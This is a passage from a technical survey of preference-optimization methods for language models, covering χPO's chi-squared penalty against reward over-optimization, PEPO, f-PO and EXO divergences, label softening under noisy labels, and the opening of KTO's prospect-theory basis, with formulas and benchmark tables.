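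GX-Chen and colleagues blame the loss of variety on a narrow target and doubt that changing the KL direction is the right fix. The target can be narrow even when several correct answers earn the same reward. For every penalty that satisfies the theorem, the Lagrangian implies that equal rewards mean equal values of $f'(\rho^*)$ and hence equal density ratios, so a correct answer that was a hundred times rarer than another under the reference model remains a hundred times rarer at the optimum. They leave the penalty unchanged and rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all the high-reward answers. In experiments with language models and molecule-generating models, they found that this improved both quality and diversity under either KL direction, and that both directions failed without it.

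## Chi-squared penalties and over-optimization

Preference training can reduce the quality of a model's responses as well as their variety. In over-optimization, the true quality of a policy's responses declines while its learned reward keeps improving. This affects DPO too, because DPO learns a reward implicitly. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to responses that the training data barely cover, and argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent it. They propose chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which replaces DPO's link function, as a remedy.

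### Over-optimization as a coverage problem

A fixed dataset contains few or no examples of most responses a model could give. The learned reward for those responses is an extrapolation, and some of the estimates are far too high. Training then moves the policy towards the overrated responses. Online methods correct these errors by collecting new judgements on the policy's current output, which is expensive.

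DPO's loss contains a penalty of its own, but it weakens as the policy moves away from the reference model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show this by expanding the loss on one pair for a small margin $m$:

$$-\log\sigma(m)\approx\log 2-\frac{m}{2}+\frac{m^2}{8}.$$

The term $-m/2$ pushes the margin wider, and $m^2/8$ limits it. If the current policy had generated both responses, the average gradient of the squared term would be proportional to that of KL(policy‖reference). But DPO's responses come from a stored dataset, so the squared term restrains the policy only on those responses and doesn't prevent it from making other responses more likely.

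The coverage coefficient measures how well samples from the reference model represent a policy $\pi$:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

averaged over prompts. It is 1 for the reference model itself. For a policy that always gives the same response, it is one divided by that response's reference probability. It also equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence with generator $(u-1)^2$.

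This coefficient limits how much worse the learned reward can be on the policy's responses than on the training data. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the reward of $y$, relative to a response from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|e(y)|\ \le\ \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}.$$

If the reference model generated the data, the expectation on the right shrinks as the number of pairs grows. KL divergence gives no comparable protection. Suppose a policy moves 1 percent of its probability to a response that the reference model produces one time in a million. KL(policy‖reference) is only 0.08, but the coverage coefficient is about 101, so the average error under the policy can be ten times the typical error under the reference model.

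Under a single-policy guarantee, the number of pairs needed to train a policy nearly as good as a comparison policy $\pi^*$ grows with the coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$, so the data only have to cover $\pi^*$. The number grows with the largest coefficient of any candidate policy under an all-policy guarantee. For example, if $\pi^*$ always gives a response with reference probability one half, its coefficient is 2. If another candidate always gives an undesirable response with reference probability one in a million, the largest coefficient is at least a million.

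A single-policy guarantee also limits how much worse training can make the model, because the reference model is a possible comparison policy, with a coefficient of 1. Methods that achieve such guarantees are usually pessimistic, meaning that they penalize responses whose rewards are uncertain. Earlier theory gives DPO only an all-policy guarantee.

### The χPO loss

Since the chi-squared divergence is the coverage coefficient up to a constant, it is a natural penalty for uncertainty. Its link is finite at a ratio of zero, however, so Huang and colleagues add reverse KL to make the DPO derivation work. The mixed generator and its link are

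$$f(u)=\tfrac12(u-1)^2+u\log u,\qquad \phi(u)=f'(u)=u+\log u,$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R_{\max}}\big[\beta\phi(\rho(y_w))-\beta\phi(\rho(y_l))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here rewards range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, and clipping limits the margin to $[-2R_{\max}, 2R_{\max}]$. A pair whose unclipped margin falls outside this range contributes no gradient, because the loss is flat there. The KL term can have a small weight, since the link $u+\gamma\log u$ has the same guarantee for any $0<\gamma\le 1$.

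At high density ratios, the term $u$ dominates χPO's link function, so making a preferred response more likely quickly increases its implicit reward. With beta at 0.1 and the rejected response unchanged, the predicted preference reaches 95 percent when the preferred response becomes 27 times as likely, whereas DPO requires it to become six trillion times as likely. At low ratios, the logarithm dominates, and χPO does little more than DPO to keep a response's probability from falling.

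The optimal policies differ in the same way. Up to constant factors, the density ratio under the mixed penalty cannot exceed $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, whereas under KL it can reach $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. With $R_{\max}/\beta=10$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. If a response has reference probability 1 in 10,000 and the maximum estimated reward, while all others have an estimated reward of zero, the KL optimum gives that response 69 percent of the time and the mixed optimum 0.09 percent. χPO therefore misses a large gain if the estimate is right, while DPO learns to give a bad response most of the time if it is wrong.

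Huang and colleagues build an example on this difference. The reference model gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.5 percent of the time, and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner is given everything except which rare response is which. In about 13 percent of datasets with 100 training pairs, neither rare response appears, so the learner has to guess. The table gives the optimal policies after a wrong guess, with beta at 0.05.

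| Policy | Safe response | Overrated rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.255 |
| DPO | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.002 |
| χPO | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0.474 |

Raising beta to 0.2 largely restores DPO's performance, and it then earns 0.42. But in an extended version of the example, DPO's shortfall relative to always giving the safe response shrinks only like $1/\log n$ as the number of pairs $n$ grows, even with the best beta. For χPO, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Adding a supervised term that raises the probability of responses from the reference model does not help DPO here.

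Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) object in *Sail into the Headwind* that the example relies on the learner changing its estimate of responses that never appear in the data, which gradient training does not necessarily do. This objection is weaker for a language model, because its responses all share the same parameters, so training on one response also changes the probabilities of others.

### The sample-complexity theorem

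The theorem for χPO has four main assumptions:

- The reference model generated both responses in every pair.
- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$.
- The set of trainable policies $\Pi$ includes the optimal policy under the mixed penalty.
- For every policy in $\Pi$, the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most $V_{\max}$.

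Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that χPO learns. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every comparison policy at once, up to constant factors:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^*}+\frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\,n}.$$

The term $\beta C^{\pi^*}$ is the cost of caution, since a strong penalty keeps the policy from matching $\pi^*$. The term with $\beta$ in the denominator is the damage from over-optimization. Neither contains the coverage coefficient of the learned policy, and the reason is a cancellation. If $\varepsilon$ is the typical reward error under the reference model, the error under the learned policy can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$, but the penalty subtracts a multiple of $\beta C^{\hat\pi}$. For any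 value of $C$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C}-\beta C\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

so however far the policy has strayed, the net error stays bounded. A KL penalty does not cancel the error in this way, because it can be small when $C$ is large.

The bound describes how errors scale, but it isn't useful for deciding how many pairs to collect. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows with $e^{4R_{\max}}$, so raising the reward range $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about nine million. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When two responses differ in reward by 5, judges prefer the better one 99.3 percent of the time, and a hundred comparisons are hardly enough to distinguish that gap from a gap of 7.

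Beta is also hard to tune because its best value is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\,C^{\pi^*}}$, and $C^{\pi^*}$ is unknown. Setting beta proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is safe for all comparison policies, but the number of pairs needed then grows with the square of $C^{\pi^*}$. Huang and colleagues prove that a better choice exists in some settings, but do not know how to find it from data. The bound on implicit rewards is hard to enforce too, because it applies to every response the model could give, while the clipping in the loss acts only on training pairs.

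χPO's robustness is to thin data, which is a different problem from flipped labels. The theorem allows judges to disagree with the true reward, but only at the Bradley–Terry rate, so the reward estimates become accurate as pairs accumulate. Flips in the records do not average out in this way. At a flip rate of 20 percent, a preference that judges express 95 percent of the time appears in 77 percent of the records, however many there are. The chi-squared penalty depends only on density ratios and cannot correct this, and *SquareχPO* (2025) treats label corruption as a separate problem.

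The result depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee when preferences need not follow any reward and can, for example, be cyclic. Some error remains at every dataset size, even when there are only two possible preference models to tell apart.

### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by training Pythia-1B on about 93,000 pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table shows the average win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors.

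| Beta | Passes over the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At a standard DPO setting, with a beta of 0.05 and one pass, DPO and χPO are indistinguishable. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates poor settings better. It avoids DPO's collapse at the lower beta, although its win rate still fell by eight points between the second and fourth passes at the higher beta.

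At the same beta, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model, so part of its advantage may come from this smaller distance, as with the other f-divergences. Huang and colleagues also tuned two extra parameters for χPO, an exponent on the density ratio and the weight of the logarithm. The reported values imply that five of the six χPO runs replaced $u$ with $u^{1/4}$, which was easier to optimise. This link allows much larger density ratios, about 500 compared with about 9 for $u+\log u$ when the logarithm has full weight and $R_{\max}/\beta=10$. The experiment is therefore better evidence for penalties stronger than KL in general than for chi-squared in particular.

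### Independent tests of χPO

Rashidinejad and Tian compared many preference losses on Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters. Two settings used existing datasets with responses from other models. In the other two, the starting model generated the responses and a reward model chose the best and worst. The table shows win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for response length) and Arena-Hard.

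| Prompts | Source of responses | AlpacaEval: start | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: χPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Other models | 8.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Other models | 4.8 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Starting model | 33.4 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 29.6 | 35.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Starting model | 33.4 | 44.2 | 44.3 | 38.4 | 34.7 |

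χPO was far behind DPO when the responses came from other models, and roughly level when they came from the starting model. This fits the theorem, which requires the reference model to have generated the data. But the starting models in the first two settings were also much weaker, and a penalty for leaving a weak model costs more.

Rashidinejad and Tian also prove that χPO can fail when the preference data do not come from the reference model. In one example with three responses, the dataset covers the best response well but contains only one comparison involving a poor response, which wins by chance. With a probability of at least 10 percent, DPO and χPO (at a beta of up to one third) both learn policies that fall short of the best available by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, however large the dataset. In another example, a good response loses its only comparison, and training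 makes an already optimal starting model worse. A small divergence from the reference model does not prevent either failure, because a response can be common under the reference model but rare in the data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested χPO on Llama-3.2-3B. On TL;DR, with a reward model as the true judge and beta at 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided over-optimization. The others peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. In ordinary training, with beta at 0.05 and one pass over the data, χPO's results against DPO were mixed. Judged by GPT-4, χPO won less often than DPO on Anthropic HH (67.2 against 71.1 percent) and scored lower on MT-Bench (5.09 against 5.39), but it won more often on AlpacaEval 2.0 (6.9 against 5.8 percent). Nguyen and colleagues' own method, which weights each pair by the product of its two density ratios, up to a limit, beat DPO on all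 three benchmarks.

### PEPO: pessimism from disagreement

Developers often train on responses from proprietary models whose probabilities they cannot obtain, so they cannot choose a reference model that matches the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) seek a single-policy guarantee for this case in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method, PEPO, infers uncertainty from disagreement between models instead of from density ratios.

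1. Split the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a slightly modified DPO loss. All the policies share a frozen base model and differ only in small added sets of weights.
3. Score each response by the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale for each prompt.
4. Sample responses in proportion to these scores.

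A response's score is the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it. If three policies give one response probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.33, its score is 0.28. If they give another 0.60, 0.02 and 0.05, its score is 0.02, and the 0.60 has little influence. Where data are plentiful, the policies should give similar probabilities, so taking the minimum does little harm.

The resulting guarantee depends on how well the true data distribution covers $\pi^*$, but the algorithm can run without access to that distribution's probabilities. The number of pairs needed grows linearly with the coverage coefficient, whereas for χPO it grows with the square when the coefficient is unknown. However, the proof treats every response as a separate item, with no generalization between similar responses, and the number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of possible responses. With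 100,000 possible tokens and responses of 200 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible responses. χPO's theorem covers general policy classes but requires data from the reference model. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a method like DPO can avoid both restrictions.

A simulation with three responses tested the effect of a mismatched reference model, using data that consisted mostly of the best response. When the reference model matched the data, PEPO and χPO both beat DPO. When the reference model gave a poor response 99.95 percent of the time, PEPO still found the best one, but χPO failed because it treated the best response's high reward as unreliable.

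In the language-model experiments, models were trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1 percent of comparisons and χPO won 70.7 percent when the starting model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2 and 82.8 percent. DPO's win rate peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off. Early stopping is not a simple fix for DPO, because the lowest validation loss did not identify its best checkpoint.

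These experiments depart from the theory in two ways. The theorem's formula for $L$ gives 32 policies even for a single prompt with 20 possible responses and a 5 percent chance of failure, but the language-model experiments used two to four, because each additional policy leaves less data for the others. The main results also take the minimum token by token, because sampling whole responses exactly is slow. Exact sampling took about 80 hours for the 805 test prompts on one GPU, compared with about 1.25 hours for the token-level version. Both versions of PEPO produce a rule for combining several models rather than a single set of weights, so PEPO is unsuitable as an intermediate stage of training.

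## Fitting the policy to a target distribution

f-DPO and χPO change the penalty for leaving the reference model, and with it the optimal policy. f-PO, the method of Han and colleagues, keeps DPO's optimal policy $\pi^*$ as the target and uses an f-divergence to measure how far the trained policy is from it. It generalises EXO, in which Ji and colleagues had already done this for one direction of the KL divergence.

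### From the target to a loss on pairs

The derivation has four steps.

1. Choose the distributions to compare. f-PO moves $\beta$ from the reward to the policy, so that DPO's implicit reward will appear in the loss:
$$\hat\pi_\theta\propto\pi_\theta^{\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\beta},\qquad \hat\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}.$$
These two are equal exactly when $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$, so minimising $D_f(\hat\pi_\theta,\hat\pi^*)$ leads a flexible enough policy to DPO's optimum.
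2. Estimate the divergence from $K$ responses sampled from the reference model, because a sum over every possible response is out of reach. Relative to the reference model, $\hat\pi_\theta$ weights a response by $\rho^\beta$ and $\hat\pi^*$ weights it by $e^r$. Normalising both sets of weights over the samples gives
$$p_i=\frac{\rho(y_i)^\beta}{\sum_j\rho(y_j)^\beta},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\,f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right).$$
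3. Set $K=2$. The policy's share for the preferred response becomes $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is DPO's margin, and the target's share becomes $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, the Bradley–Terry probability.
4. Replace the unknown rewards with labels. A preference dataset records only which response won, which suggests target shares of 1 and 0. Some divergences are infinite for such a target, so f-PO softens the labels to $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

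The loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-PO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(m)}{1-\varepsilon}\right)+\varepsilon\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Han and colleagues prove that the loss in step 2 equals the full divergence as $K$ goes to infinity. This guarantee does not hold at $K=2$, where the loss compares distributions over only two responses. A policy can match any such distribution for a single pair, so the picture of a rigid policy choosing between distant peaks no longer applies directly. The divergence still controls how much weight each pair gets.

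### DPO, EXO and the alpha family

With $f(u)=-\log u$, the divergence is KL(target‖policy), and the loss is $-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$ plus a constant. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m)$, the DPO loss.

With $f(u)=u\log u$, the divergence is KL(policy‖target) and the loss is EXO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EXO}}=\sigma(m)\log\frac{\sigma(m)}{1-\varepsilon}+\sigma(-m)\log\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\varepsilon}.$$

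Han and colleagues swap the usual names of the two directions.

Ji and colleagues prefer KL(policy‖target) because maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising that divergence. With many samples per prompt, EXO therefore follows the same gradient as reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues also argue that the direction of the divergence matters in practice. Reweighting a language model by a reward can produce distributions that no efficient token-by-token model can represent, so the policy can only approximate them.

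The alpha-divergence connects the two losses. For a pair, it simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha}=\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha}\sigma(m)^{1-\alpha}-\varepsilon^{\alpha}\sigma(-m)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

which approaches EXO as $\alpha\to0$ and DPO with softened labels as $\alpha\to1$. Differentiating it gives the weight that replaces $\sigma(-m)$ in DPO's gradient:

$$w_\alpha(m)=\frac{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)}{\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\sigma(m)}\right)^{\alpha}-\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(-m)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

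For EXO, the limit is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,(m^*-m)$, where $m^*=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. The table gives the weights at $\varepsilon=0.001$, the value used in both papers' experiments with pairs on Pythia 2.8B.

| Margin | DPO, softened ($\alpha\to1$) | Alpha 0.1 | EXO ($\alpha\to0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
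| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, whereas EXO favors pairs with a margin near zero and gives very little weight to those that the policy confidently ranks against their labels. This is roughly what mode-seeking means for pairwise data. Both EXO and softened DPO stop widening the margin of a correctly ranked pair at $m^*$, which is 6.9 here, but EXO gives the pair more weight before it reaches that margin. At a margin of 3, EXO's weight is almost four times that of softened DPO.

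### Tests on small models

Ji and colleagues' cleanest comparison used GPT-2 Large and film reviews, with the log-odds of a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They plotted reward against KL(policy‖reference) to account for differences in how far each loss moved the policy. EXO earned more reward than DPO at the same distance. They then replaced the preference pairs with $K$ responses scored by a learned reward model. As $K$ rose from 4 to 8, EXO's curve began to stabilize, whereas the corresponding version of DPO got worse. On 256 sampled continuations of one prompt, DPO also gave too much probability to responses that were rare under the starting model, as expected of a mass-covering fit.

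The better-known results come from Pythia 2.8B. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the starting model's and with the preferred responses in the dataset, judging each pair in both orders. All three losses in the table train the policy directly on preference pairs.

| Loss | TL;DR: against starting model (%) | TL;DR: against preferred (%) | Anthropic HH: against starting model (%) | Anthropic HH: against preferred (%) |
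|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| f-PO, alpha 0.1 | 84.0 | 61.5 | 80.5 | 56.0 |

The 26-point gap between DPO and EXO on TL;DR is too large to be chance, but the settings may explain part of it. Han and colleagues copied the DPO and EXO figures from Ji and colleagues, who ran DPO with EXO's settings, including a beta of 0.5, and report tuning only for EXO. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, DPO with the same base model won 48.5 percent of comparisons with the preferred responses on Anthropic HH, versus 37.0 percent here. The setups differ, but DPO can evidently do better than this baseline.

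f-PO's lead over EXO is much less certain. On TL;DR against the starting model it amounts to a single prompt, and even the 7.5 points on Anthropic HH are little more than one standard error of the difference. Han and colleagues also picked alpha from a sweep on Anthropic HH, judged by the same kind of win rate. The sweep is useful in another way, though: their own runs approached DPO's result as alpha neared 1, so the advantage of small alphas is not just an artefact of copied baselines.

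When the policies were trained on four scored responses per prompt, f-PO won 87.5 percent of TL;DR comparisons with the starting model. Han and colleagues' table lists 84.5 percent for EXO, but Ji and colleagues reported 88.5, so the lower figure looks like a copying error. With Ji and colleagues' figure, EXO scores higher than f-PO on both TL;DR measures but lower on both Anthropic HH measures (83.5 against 85.0 percent, and 60.0 against 63.5).

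The advantage of KL(policy‖target) may also shrink with stronger models. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapted EXO's loss to image generators and compared it with the DPO equivalent. In comparisons judged by a model of human preferences, images from the adapted loss won 73 percent of the time when both methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 52 percent with the larger SDXL and 55 percent with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

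### The benchmark runs and SimPO's score

For their tests on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Han and colleagues changed the margin as well as the divergence. They took it from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, a preference loss without a reference model. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$m_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma,$$

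where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a target that the difference in scores should exceed. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m_{\mathrm{SimPO}})$. With beta at 2.5 and $\gamma$ at 1.4, the preferred response must average 0.56 more in log-probability per token before the predicted preference reaches even 50 percent.

Meng and colleagues scored responses by average log-probability because it resembles the quantity that guides text generation. DPO rewards a change in probability relative to the reference model, which does not necessarily make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Without division by length, the model drifted towards longer, worse responses.

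Using this score in f-PO breaks the derivation, because the target was a reweighted reference model and this score leaves out the reference model. Han and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as an approximation to the missing reference term, $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. That term varies from pair to pair and can be negative, so a single positive constant is a crude substitute. The runs are best read as SimPO with a different function applied to its margin.

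The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard. Han and colleagues copied SimPO's figures from the original paper.

| Starting model | Alpha in f-PO | AlpacaEval: SimPO | AlpacaEval: f-PO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | Arena-Hard: f-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.99 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 0.925 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
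| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.99 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 0.99 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 33.8 | 33.5 |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, f-PO's AlpacaEval score is 5 points above DPO's 40.3. SimPO alone accounts for 4.4 of those points, so the change of divergence and all other differences together account for the remaining 0.6.

One of those differences is how the training data was labelled. Meng and colleagues used a model called PairRM to choose the better and worse responses for this setting. Han and colleagues say they trained on a version labelled by ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and Meng and colleagues note that ArmoRM's rankings gave significantly better results. The 0.6 points could easily come from the labels.

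The alpha values are another reason for doubt. Han and colleagues tuned alpha and reported the best result for each setting, and the best values are close to 1, where the loss is almost the same as SimPO's. With alpha at 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the two losses weight a pair within about 2 percent of each other for any margin between −3 and 3. On the Mistral base model, f-PO and SimPO had the same beta, $\gamma$ and learning rate, so they should differ only by this slight change in the loss. A gain of 2.2 points from so small a change is surprising, and variation between training runs is at least as plausible an explanation. f-PO also did better on a set of six academic tests, by an average of 1.4 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2.0 for the Mistral base model, but the same doubt applies to those gains.

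The best alpha was 0.1 on Pythia, close to EXO, and 0.925 or more on the larger models, close to DPO. The experiments don't support a general preference for mode-seeking losses. They suggest that the choice of score matters more than the choice of divergence once the starting model is reasonably good.

### What the softening constant does when labels are wrong

In f-PO and EXO, $\varepsilon$ prevents infinite divergences. Losses designed for noisy preferences also soften the labels, but their constant is an estimated flip rate. In those losses, a value of 0.001 would mean that one label in a thousand is wrong, which is far too optimistic for most preference data.

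Suppose that one response is clearly better, but a fraction $\eta$ of the records name the other one. Setting the average gradient to zero gives the margin that each loss learns:

$$\text{softened DPO: }\ \sigma(m)=1-\eta-\varepsilon(1-2\eta),\qquad \text{EXO: }\ m=(1-2\eta)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The table shows the resulting predicted preference for the better response at a flip rate of 20 percent.

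| $\varepsilon$ | Softened DPO (%) | EXO (%) | Either loss, no flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 79.9 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| 0.01 | 79.4 | 94.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.1 | 74.0 | 78.9 | 90.0 |

The constant $\varepsilon$ is introduced for numerical reasons, and a small value hardly affects DPO's prediction, which follows the preference records. In EXO, $\varepsilon$ determines much of how confident the policy becomes, because KL(policy‖target) averages the log-odds of the labels, and those grow without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

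It also means that the losses no longer share an optimum. Every divergence leads to $\pi^*$ if the true rewards supply the target shares in step 3, but with constant labels only unsoftened DPO recovers the Bradley–Terry margin. If 80 percent of records favour a response because judges disagree, that margin is 1.39, while EXO at $\varepsilon=0.001$ gives 4.14. If the judges were unanimous and the other 20 percent are recording errors, EXO's larger margin is closer to the truth. The records are identical in both cases, so no value of $\varepsilon$ can distinguish them.

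Setting $\varepsilon$ equal to the flip rate doesn't undo the flips either, because the flips and the softening both move the prediction towards 50 percent. With both set to 20 percent, softened DPO predicts 68 percent and EXO predicts 70 percent. In Li and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 worked better than 0.1 or 0.001, but they tuned it on ordinary labels. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they used 0.1.

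EXO partly protects against a flipped label once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. When the margin, measured in favor of the wrong label, is −6, EXO's weight is about a thirtieth of DPO's. This protection comes mainly from the divergence, since raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.1 only lowers the weight from 0.032 to 0.020. It is absent early in training, when the margin is near zero and EXO gives a wrong label more than three times DPO's weight. The same mechanism makes EXO slow to learn from a correct label when the policy confidently misranks the pair.

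Ji and colleagues warn that an accurate reward matters more for a mode-seeking objective, which concentrates the policy on the responses with the highest reward. In their dialogue experiments with a learned reward model, lowering the policy's beta below 0.5 kept raising the win rate measured by that model, while the win rate measured by GPT-4 fell.

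## Learning from single labelled responses: the KTO loss

DPO, f-DPO, χPO and the pairwise form of f-PO all learn from two responses to the same prompt. But much of the feedback on a deployed model is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) trains on such unpaired feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992.

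### Prospect theory and human-aware losses

Consider a gamble that wins $100 with a probability of 80 percent and loses $100 otherwise. Its expected value is $60, but most people would give it up for far less, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh note in *Humanline* (2025). Prospect theory explains this with a value function. People judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point $z_0$, and its subjective value depends on the distance $d=|z-z_0|$:

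$$v_{\text{gain}}=d^{\,\alpha},\qquad v_{\text{loss}}=-\lambda\,d^{\,\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, each additional dollar matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point (diminishing sensitivity). When $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion). In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median values were 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$. A person with those values would value the gamble about as much as a guaranteed $30.

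The full theory also describes how people distort probabilities. KTO leaves this out because people never see the probabilities of everything a language model might write.

Ethayarajh and colleagues use the value function to define a class of human-aware losses (HALOs). A loss belongs to the class if it can take the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a\;v\big(s(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[s(y')]\big)\Big]+C,$$

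where $s(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response times a scaling factor, $v$ never decreases, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses that sets the reference point. The coefficient $a$ and the constant $C$ may depend on the data but not on the policy. DPO fits this form with $s(y)=\beta\log\rho(y)$, $v=\log\sigma$ and $a=-1$, if $Q$ always gives the rejected response. In DPO, then, the reference point is the score of the rejected response. The clipped loss of PPO also belongs to the class.

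This is a loose definition of "human-aware", because it doesn't require $v$ to have loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. DPO's $\log\sigma$ becomes steeper as losses grow. The definition still excludes some loss functions. When the policy equals the reference model, every log-ratio is zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value whichever model that is.

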